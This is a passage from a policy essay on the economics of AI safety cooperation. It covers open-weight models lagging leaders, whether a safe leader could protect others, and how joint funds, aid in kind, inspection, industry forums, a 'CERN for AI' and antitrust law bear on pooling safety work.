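Some of the most capable systems outside the leading companies are open-weight models, whose developers publish the trained parameters so that anyone can run and modify them. American government evaluators estimated that one of these, DeepSeek V4, was about eight months behind the best American models. The gap may vary widely between tasks.

Fudenberg and Koh assume that danger comes only from the leader's capability above the safety level. Under that assumption, an open model that stays eight months behind the leader never adds any danger. But if the danger depends on what a system can do rather than on its rank, the lag only delays the danger by eight months.

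Open release also removes the safeguard in Choi and colleagues' model. A company can shut down its own service if a system proves unsafe, but it can't recall copies that other people have downloaded.

A lag still gives the leader time to prepare, and Gan's formulas can be used to estimate how much. Suppose a follower reaches each level of capability eight months after a leader going at full speed would have reached it. In Gan's baseline, the leader finishes the takeoff period after 18 months, when the follower is about a fifth of the way along the capability scale. About three quarters of the hazard comes after the halfway point, which the follower reaches about five months after the leader finishes.

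The leader has much less time if it slows down to be careful. The table shows what happens if it reduces its research while the follower keeps going at full speed. The third column shows the risk in Gan's model if every laboratory went at the leader's pace.

| Leader's research share | Leader finishes | Risk at that pace | Follower passes halfway | Follower finishes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | Month 18 | 75% | 5 months after the leader finishes | 8 months after |
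| 25% | Month 22 | 66% | 1 month after | 4 months after |
| 11% | Month 28 | 53% | 5 months before | 2 months before |

A leader that cut its research to 25% would use up half its lead for a fairly small reduction in risk. If it cut its research to 11%, the follower would overtake it, and the risk would still be above one half.

Instead of slowing down, a careful leader could move computing power from its customers to safety research. When laboratories in Gan's model spend 25% of their computing power on safety and the other 75% on capability research, the risk falls to 53.6% and the takeoff period lasts about 16 months. But they would have no computing power left to serve customers, so somebody would have to replace the lost income.

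### Whether a safe leader could protect everyone

If the leader finishes first and safely, it might use its AI to protect the world from other developers' systems. Safety would then be close to a best-shot good even if most developers remained careless. Armstrong and colleagues effectively assume this when they end the race with the first success. In Gan's model, the danger ends when the takeoff period does. Gan suggests this may be because an AI still under control could help align its successors. That would protect people from the leader's later systems, but not necessarily from other developers' systems.

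The leader could protect others because it has both a stronger system and a head start. Its AI could look for flaws in widely used software and help the owners fix them before a weaker model found them. It could also help governments detect a dangerous virus early or design a vaccine. If attackers' models are always a year behind those of defenders, the defenders might stay ahead indefinitely.

A head start helps only if the defences are ready in time. Suppose the leader is eight months ahead, spends three of them checking that its own system is safe, and then needs six months to develop a defence and get people to use it. The follower would reach the same capability a month before the defence was in place. The leader also can't install most defences itself, so a hospital that never updates its software remains exposed however quickly the leader finds the flaw.

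Defenders may also have to succeed every time. If a defence stops 99% of serious attempts and attempts are independent, the chance that at least one succeeds is about 10% over ten attempts and 63% over a hundred. That might be tolerable if each attack does limited damage, but if a single success would be catastrophic, a defence would have to be close to perfect or keep most attempts from being made.

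The most reliable way to prevent attempts might be to stop other developers from building dangerous systems. A company or state that could do that would have enormous power over everyone else, and other countries would have little reason to trust it. Some might speed up their own programmes to avoid depending on it.

Hoping to become the protector could make the race worse. A company that believes it is the most careful has a reason to finish first, and several companies can believe this at once. When Gan doubles how much arriving early matters for winning the prize, the three laboratories devote all the computing power they can to capability research. The takeoff period shrinks from 18 months to 14.6, and the risk rises from 75% to 81%. A leader that meant to protect everyone would do better to gain its lead without frightening its rivals into speeding up, which is difficult if they can't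 verify its intentions.

Three measurements would help settle the question. The first is how far followers trail on the tasks that could lead to a catastrophe, since an average over all tasks may be misleading. The second is how long a defence takes to reach the last vulnerable target, not just the typical one. The third is a direct test of protection. Researchers could give defenders the newest model and several months to prepare, then have attackers try to break in with an older open model.

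Suppose the defenders in such a trial protected 95% of targets within two months but needed 14 months for the rest. With an eight-month lag, attackers would still find 5% of targets open. The leader would have prevented most of the damage from attacks that stay local, such as theft from a single company. It would have done much less to limit the damage from an engineered virus, which could spread worldwide from one unprotected place.

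## What to pool and who should pay

A joint fund can buy research, help developers adopt it, or pay inspectors to check that they have. The best use of the money depends on whether the largest effort, the total effort or the smallest effort determines the level of safety.

### One programme with many funders

On the best-shot view, everyone who benefits should share the cost of one excellent research programme, or a few, and make sure that all of them can use the results. Their contributions must lead the provider to do more than it would have done anyway. In the three-country example, A stops at 9 units when it works alone, although 36 are efficient. Suppose B and C promise to cover half the cost of every unit above 9. Each extra unit then costs A 0.5, so A continues until its marginal benefit, 3/√X, falls to 0.5, at X = 36. B and C together owe 13.5. If B pays 9 and C pays 4.5, the net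 benefits are 13.5 for A, 15 for B and 7.5 for C, and all three do better than when A worked alone.

The funders should agree with the provider on access to the results before the work starts, while the provider still needs their money. A contract could list what the provider must publish, set a deadline and allow an outside team to rerun the main experiments. The contract could also have the funders pay in stages, as the provider uses the promised computing power for safety research. Staged payments might not have saved OpenAI's Superalignment team, but any outside funders would have kept the money they had not yet paid.

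Some results will also have commercial value. *International Institutions for Advanced AI* (Ho, Barnhart and colleagues, 2023) suggests publishing whatever matters for safety and letting the member states own the other innovations jointly or license them cheaply. The idea comes from CERN, the European particle physics laboratory.

### A fund for several approaches

On the summation view, the money should go to several programmes that rely on different assumptions, and each programme should be large enough to make progress. A single committee may favour approaches that fit its beliefs, so the contributors to a $300 million fund could appoint two independent panels and let each choose one $150 million programme.

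Keeping the contributors in is harder. Suppose the three countries have equal stakes of 2. Together they would buy 36 units at a cost of 12 each, and each would get a benefit of 24, for a net benefit of 12. If one leaves, the other two buy only 16 units, but the one that left gets a benefit of 16 and pays nothing. Payments between the countries can't solve this, because each would need a net benefit of at least 16 to stay, or 48 in total, and the agreement produces a total net benefit of only 36.

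Economists who study environmental treaties often find this result. *Public good agreements under the weakest-link technology* (Caparrós and Finus, 2016) reviews their work and reports that, for summation goods, usually only small groups of countries have a reason to stay in an agreement.

A fund could give its members something that outsiders don't get, such as time on a shared computer or cheap licences for commercial by-products. In the example, each member would stay if these extras were worth more than 4 to it. The safety results could remain public.

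### Help for the developers furthest behind

On the weakest-link view, the money should go to whoever would otherwise do least. In the three-country example, C contributes at most 1 unit, and A and B have no reason to contribute more than that. Suppose A offers to pay half of C's costs. C is then willing to contribute 4 units, the efficient level, and A and B match it. The subsidy costs A 2, but A's payoff after the subsidy still rises from 5 to 6. B's payoff rises from 3 to 4 and C's from 1 to 2.

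Research can have the same effect if it makes a safety method cheaper for the developer that finds it most expensive. *On the voluntary provision of “weakest‐link” public goods* (Barbieri and Malueg, 2019) studies a model in which the parties have private information and finds that everyone gains when even one party's costs are likely to be lower. A fund that took the weakest-link view would therefore still support some research, aimed at reducing the alignment tax for developers that are not using existing methods.

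Funders also have to choose between giving money and doing some of the work themselves. The American government gave aid in kind in 2003 by sending medical teams to Asia to help control the SARS outbreak. *Foreign aid and weakest-link international public goods* (Lei, Tucker and Vesely, 2007) compares the two kinds of aid in a model with one rich and one poor country.

The table applies their equations to a rich country with an income of 10 and a poor one with an income of 2. A country's payoff is its private spending multiplied by the shared level of safety, and each row with aid shows the amount that is best for the rich country.

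| Aid | Safety | Rich country's payoff | Poor country's payoff |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1 | 9 × 1 = 9 | 1 × 1 = 1 |
| 2 in cash | 2 | 6 × 2 = 12 | 2 × 2 = 4 |
| 2.5 in kind | 2.5 | 5 × 2.5 = 12.5 | 2 × 2.5 = 5 |

The rich country gains from giving even if it cares only about itself. Help in kind works better than cash here because the poor country would spend part of any cash on other things. With incomes of 9 and 3, however, the best gift is 1 in either form, and the results are identical. With incomes of 8 and 4, the rich country has no reason to give anything.

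Lei and colleagues then tested the choice between cash and help in kind on 140 students in New Zealand, who played in fixed pairs for 30 rounds. Each pair had 10 units of experimental money, divided either 6.25 to 3.75 or 8.25 to 1.75. The payoffs were designed so that, in theory, neither the kind of aid nor the division would affect the outcome. In practice, cash produced more of the public good when the division was fairly equal, and help in kind produced more when it was very unequal. When rich players could choose, they preferred to give in kind, even where that was not in their interest. Most pairs provided too little of the good under either system.

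Cash also has some theoretical support. According to Lei and colleagues, *Weakest-link public goods* (Vicary and Sandler, 2002) showed that cash can be the better choice when both countries are equally efficient at producing the good. Caparrós and Finus add that the case for cash is stronger when the recipient can do the work more cheaply than the donor.

A leading AI company can probably install a monitoring system more cheaply than a small developer that has never built one, which is a reason to give help in kind rather than cash. The donor could lend engineers or supply ready-made tests and safety training data. Cash is also risky because the developer could spend it on making its systems more capable.

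Help in kind only partly avoids that risk. In the table, the poor country cuts its own safety spending from 1 to 0 when it receives such help. A small developer might likewise stop paying for its own tests and use the savings to train a larger model. Donors could offer help only if the developer maintains its own safety budget.

Aid of either kind suits a developer that wants to be careful but can't afford to be. Some of the companies with the lowest grades in the *AI Safety Index* are rich, or belong to rich groups, and have other reasons for neglecting safety. They would need a payment tied to better practice, like the one to country C, or a legal requirement.

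### When an agreement can hold

Countries have less reason to leave an agreement on a weakest-link good than one on a summation good, because a country that leaves and contributes less also lowers the level of the good for itself. Caparrós and Finus examine when this is enough to keep every member in. In their model, members choose the contributions that maximise their joint payoff, while each outsider maximises its own. An agreement can hold if the members' joint payoff is at least the sum of what each would get by being the only one to leave.

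The three-country example, with its original stakes of 3, 2 and 1, just passes this test.

| Country | Payoff if all three cooperate | Payoff if it leaves |
|---|---|---|
| A | 8 | 6.75 |
| B | 4 | 4 |
| C | 0 | 1 |
| Total | 12 | 11.75 |

If A left, B and C would choose a level of 2.25, lower than A wants. C still needs a payment of at least 1 to stay, and A would pay up to 1.25.

Caparrós and Finus prove more generally that without payments, unequal countries fail to cooperate on a weakest-link good, but well-designed payments can sustain even an agreement that includes every country. Some kinds of inequality help cooperation. This result is much more hopeful than the one for summation goods, where no payment could keep three equal countries together.

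The margin in the example is narrow, however. If C demanded 1.3, A would do better to leave. The model also assumes that members contribute what they agreed to. But a developer could accept the payment, skip the expensive safeguards and report that it had applied them all, so this kind of agreement needs inspection.

### Standards, inspection and the case of smallpox

The eradication of smallpox is probably the best-known success with a weakest-link good. As long as the virus circulated anywhere, travellers could carry it back to countries that had eliminated it, so those countries had to keep vaccinating. Suppose a rich country spends $100 million a year vaccinating against a disease it no longer has. If it pays $50 million towards eradication abroad and the campaign succeeds, it recovers the money within six months once it stops vaccinating. Rich countries did help pay for vaccination in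 poorer ones, and in 1980 the World Health Organization declared smallpox eradicated.

Doctors had been vaccinating people against smallpox since the 1790s, so the eradication campaign depended less on discovery than on workers who could reach the remaining cases and report new ones. Research still made vaccination easier, for example by producing a freeze-dried vaccine that survived hot climates.

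Smallpox eradication had several advantages that AI safety lacks. No country gained by keeping the virus, whereas a developer can gain sales by skipping safeguards. Health workers could see whether a person had smallpox, but an inspector may not be able to tell whether an AI system is safe. Countries could also stop vaccinating once the virus was gone, while developers must repeat their precautions with every new model.

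Minimum standards can deter the developer that profits from carelessness, but only if the expected penalty exceeds the saving. Suppose a company saves $70 million by leaving out a safeguard, and inspectors detect this one time in four. The fine would have to be more than $280 million. If they detected it seven times in ten, just over $100 million would be enough. Better inspection therefore makes smaller, more realistic fines effective. Every country exposed to the danger benefits from it, which is a good reason to pay for inspectors jointly. Joint funding would also make inspectors less dependent on the companies they inspect.

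A voluntary accord in which companies promise internal controls and outside audits could help in the same way, but only with the companies that sign it. If safety is a weakest-link good, the accord's value depends on whether the least careful developers sign it and whether anyone checks what they do.

### What companies and governments already pool

The Frontier Model Forum is an industry nonprofit through which leading AI companies work together on safety. Felstead (2025), in *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks*, lists its members as Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. The Forum's AI Safety Fund supports independent research, which suits the summation view because the money brings in people and ideas from outside the companies.

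The forum does less for the weakest link. The four companies with the highest scores in the *AI Safety Index* all belong to it or have a parent company that does, but none of the five with the lowest scores is on Felstead's list. Members have a voluntary arrangement for sharing information, though very few details are public. A warning shared only among members does not help a careless developer outside the group.

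Companies can also pool their skill at testing. In 2025, OpenAI and Anthropic each ran its own safety tests on the other's models. This needed no joint fund, and each company could find problems that the other's tests had missed. But they tested only models that were already public, so the results came too late to prevent a release. Felstead hopes that clearer law would allow them to go further. He also suggests that companies share computing power for safety work, which would give smaller laboratories help in kind.

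Government grants often pay for work that people in other countries can use. *Prioritizing International AI Research, Not Regulation* (Frazier, 2024) gives the example of £8.5 million that Britain announced in 2024 for research on AI safety testing. In the same month, a group of US senators recommended spending at least $32 billion a year on AI innovation, but their proposals for studying its risks were much less specific.

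Frazier finds a useful model in the American car industry. Insurers developed crash tests because safer cars would mean fewer claims. Their research organisation, the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, publishes its methods and results, which regulators use to improve the law. A core group of fewer than ten engineers and scientists designs and runs the tests on new cars.

If AI safety is a weakest-link good, a similar organisation for AI could help by showing customers and regulators which systems are least safe. Insurers and large customers would have a reason to pay for it, since they bear some of the cost of accidents. But car buyers care about crash tests partly because they will be in the car. An AI company's customers may care much less about a rare catastrophe that would mostly harm other people. Crash tests also imitate accidents that have happened many times, and nobody has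 a comparable record of AI catastrophes.

### A CERN for AI safety

The most ambitious proposal for pooling is the AI Safety Project, one of four international institutions described by Ho and colleagues, several of whom worked at Google DeepMind or OpenAI and others at universities. The project would recruit leading researchers and give them a lot of computing power, skilled engineers and access to advanced models under agreements with AI companies. Ho and colleagues base it on CERN and ITER, an international nuclear fusion project, but they don't think governments have to run it. They expect the American and British governments, leading AI companies and civil society groups to start it, and others to join later.

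The project fits the best-shot view, because many funders would pay for one large effort. It would also let a state that could never afford such a laboratory contribute to one.

Ho and colleagues say one of their two main doubts is that the project might draw safety researchers away from the companies, where they can see how developers build new systems and can influence decisions about them. If 20 of a company's 50 safety researchers left for the joint laboratory, the world's research might improve while that company's own systems became less safe. Ho and colleagues suggest that researchers could hold positions in both places.

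They also have doubts about giving researchers access to models. Researchers who can study a model closely may be able to copy it, so companies may refuse to let them in, and a leak could spread dangerous technology. The project could limit its membership and divide sensitive information among separate teams. Researchers can also develop many tests just by sending questions to a model through the company's ordinary service. To study a model's inner workings, they need its parameters, but an older, less sensitive model may be good enough. These measures would protect the companies but weaken one of the main arguments for the project, which is that outsiders lack access to the newest models. Ho and colleagues conclude that it remains to be seen whether the project is the best way to improve safety.

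Frazier considers a broader "CERN for AI" that would study the risks and abilities of advanced systems. He supports international pooling because data, computing power and expertise are scarce, and because secure funding from many states could make researchers more independent. But he thinks a CERN for AI is unlikely to work, because CERN came out of unusual historical conditions and particle physics differs from AI research in important ways.

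Frazier prefers a body like the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change, which assesses climate science. Experts would meet at fixed intervals to agree on what AI systems can do and what dangers they pose. This would cost much less and suit a field whose researchers work in many places. It would also help funders see which problems others have neglected. However, a panel that only reviews research would not make up for a shortage of it, so it would work better alongside a fund than in place of one.

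### Keeping leading developers responsible

If everyone is responsible for AI safety, the companies that build the most powerful systems may feel less responsible. Blomquist and colleagues take this objection seriously because there is now a clear moral argument that the leading companies and states should act. When critics asked about its own products, a company could use its contribution to a global fund as an excuse.

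Funders can reduce this danger by separating payment for research from responsibility for harm. A joint fund might pay to develop a monitoring system, for example. Each developer would still be legally responsible for installing it and for any damage its own AI caused, even if that developer had contributed to the fund.

Contributors need not share the cost of the fund equally either. Blomquist and colleagues cite the United Nations climate convention, which recognises "common but differentiated responsibilities". Poorer countries had feared that limits on emissions would slow their growth, and they may fear the same of AI safety rules. If the fund charged developers according to the computing power they used for training, a company that used 40% of the total would pay $400 million towards a $1 billion fund. A country that developed no advanced AI would pay nothing, though it might choose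 to contribute for its own protection.

Blomquist and colleagues also suggest starting with national and regional rules, where it is easier to see who is responsible. They point out that the Three Mile Island accident first led to safety improvements within the United States and only later contributed to international standards. This approach is sensible for dangers that begin locally and give some warning, but less suitable for a system that could cause worldwide harm the first time it failed.

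### When a fund replaces private spending

A joint fund may also lead companies to spend less of their own money. This objection is strongest under summation. In the three-country example, A provides 9 units by itself. If B and C create a fund that buys 5, A cuts its own contribution to 4, so the total stays at 9 and no one is safer.

Under best-shot, a badly designed fund could make things worse. If B and C used their 5 units to run a separate programme, A would free ride on it, as it did when B provided 4 units alone, and the level of safety would fall from 9 to 5.

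With a weakest-link good, the fund can instead increase what developers contribute themselves. When A pays half of C's costs, A and B raise their own contributions from 1 to 4, because their extra effort is no longer wasted. So funding the developer furthest behind is less likely to replace the leaders' own spending than funding research the leaders would have done anyway.

A research fund can protect itself by paying only for work beyond what the provider already does, as B and C did when they subsidised units after A's ninth. That baseline is hard to establish, because a company that expected a subsidy might first cut its safety budget so that it could later claim to be expanding it. An audited average of several earlier years would be harder to manipulate than last year's figure, but it would require most companies to reveal more about their spending than they do now.

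Blomquist and colleagues warn that companies may do less safety research if they are expected to share every discovery while paying for the work themselves. A fund could pay them to publish. For example, if a company would lose an $80 million advantage by sharing a method, the fund could offer slightly more than that. The payment would be worthwhile only if other developers used the method and the extra protection was worth the price.

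### Antitrust law

Competition law may also discourage AI companies from working together. In the United States, the Sherman Act prohibits agreements between companies that restrain trade. Courts treat some of these as automatically illegal, including agreements to fix prices, divide markets or restrict output. They judge most others under the "rule of reason", weighing the benefits to competition against the harm.

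Felstead thinks most safety cooperation would probably survive a legal challenge. Companies could test each other's models or share accident reports without much legal risk, as long as they did not exchange information such as prices or release dates. But the rules are unclear enough that a company's lawyers might advise against cooperating.

US antitrust law already gives joint research some protection. The National Cooperative Research and Production Act requires courts to apply the rule of reason to joint research contracts. Partners that notify the government can also limit damages to the actual loss instead of three times that amount. These protections should cover much of what a best-shot or summation fund would do.

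The government's guidelines on cooperation between competitors used to offer further reassurance, but it withdrew them in December 2024. They would have been of limited use to a best-shot programme anyway, because they treated joint research as safe if at least three independent research efforts could take its place, and a best-shot programme would concentrate the work in very few places.

Agreements to stop or delay development carry the greatest legal risk, because a court could see them as restrictions on output. Felstead compares four ways companies could pause after a model fails a test for dangerous abilities.

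| How the pause happens | Legal risk |
|---|---|
| Each company decides for itself, with no agreement | Little |
| Companies sign a contract to pause | Considerable |
| Companies use the same auditor and all promise to pause if any model fails | Uncertain, but an independent auditor and objective tests would help their case |
| A law requires them to pause | None |

Congress could change this by allowing temporary pauses for specific safety reasons. It made a similar exception in 2015, with a law that lets companies share information about computer security threats without breaking antitrust law. The Law Reform Institute has drafted a version for dangerous AI models, which covers the exchange of information and assistance, and Felstead supports it. The government could also publish new guidelines, which would be quicker, but private parties could still sue and a later administration could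 change the policy.

Antitrust law is therefore a weak objection to a joint research fund and a stronger one to a private agreement on minimum caution. Companies that wanted every American developer to pause at the same danger level would take less legal risk by asking for a law than by signing a contract. A law would also bind developers that refused to sign, though not foreign developers outside its jurisdiction.
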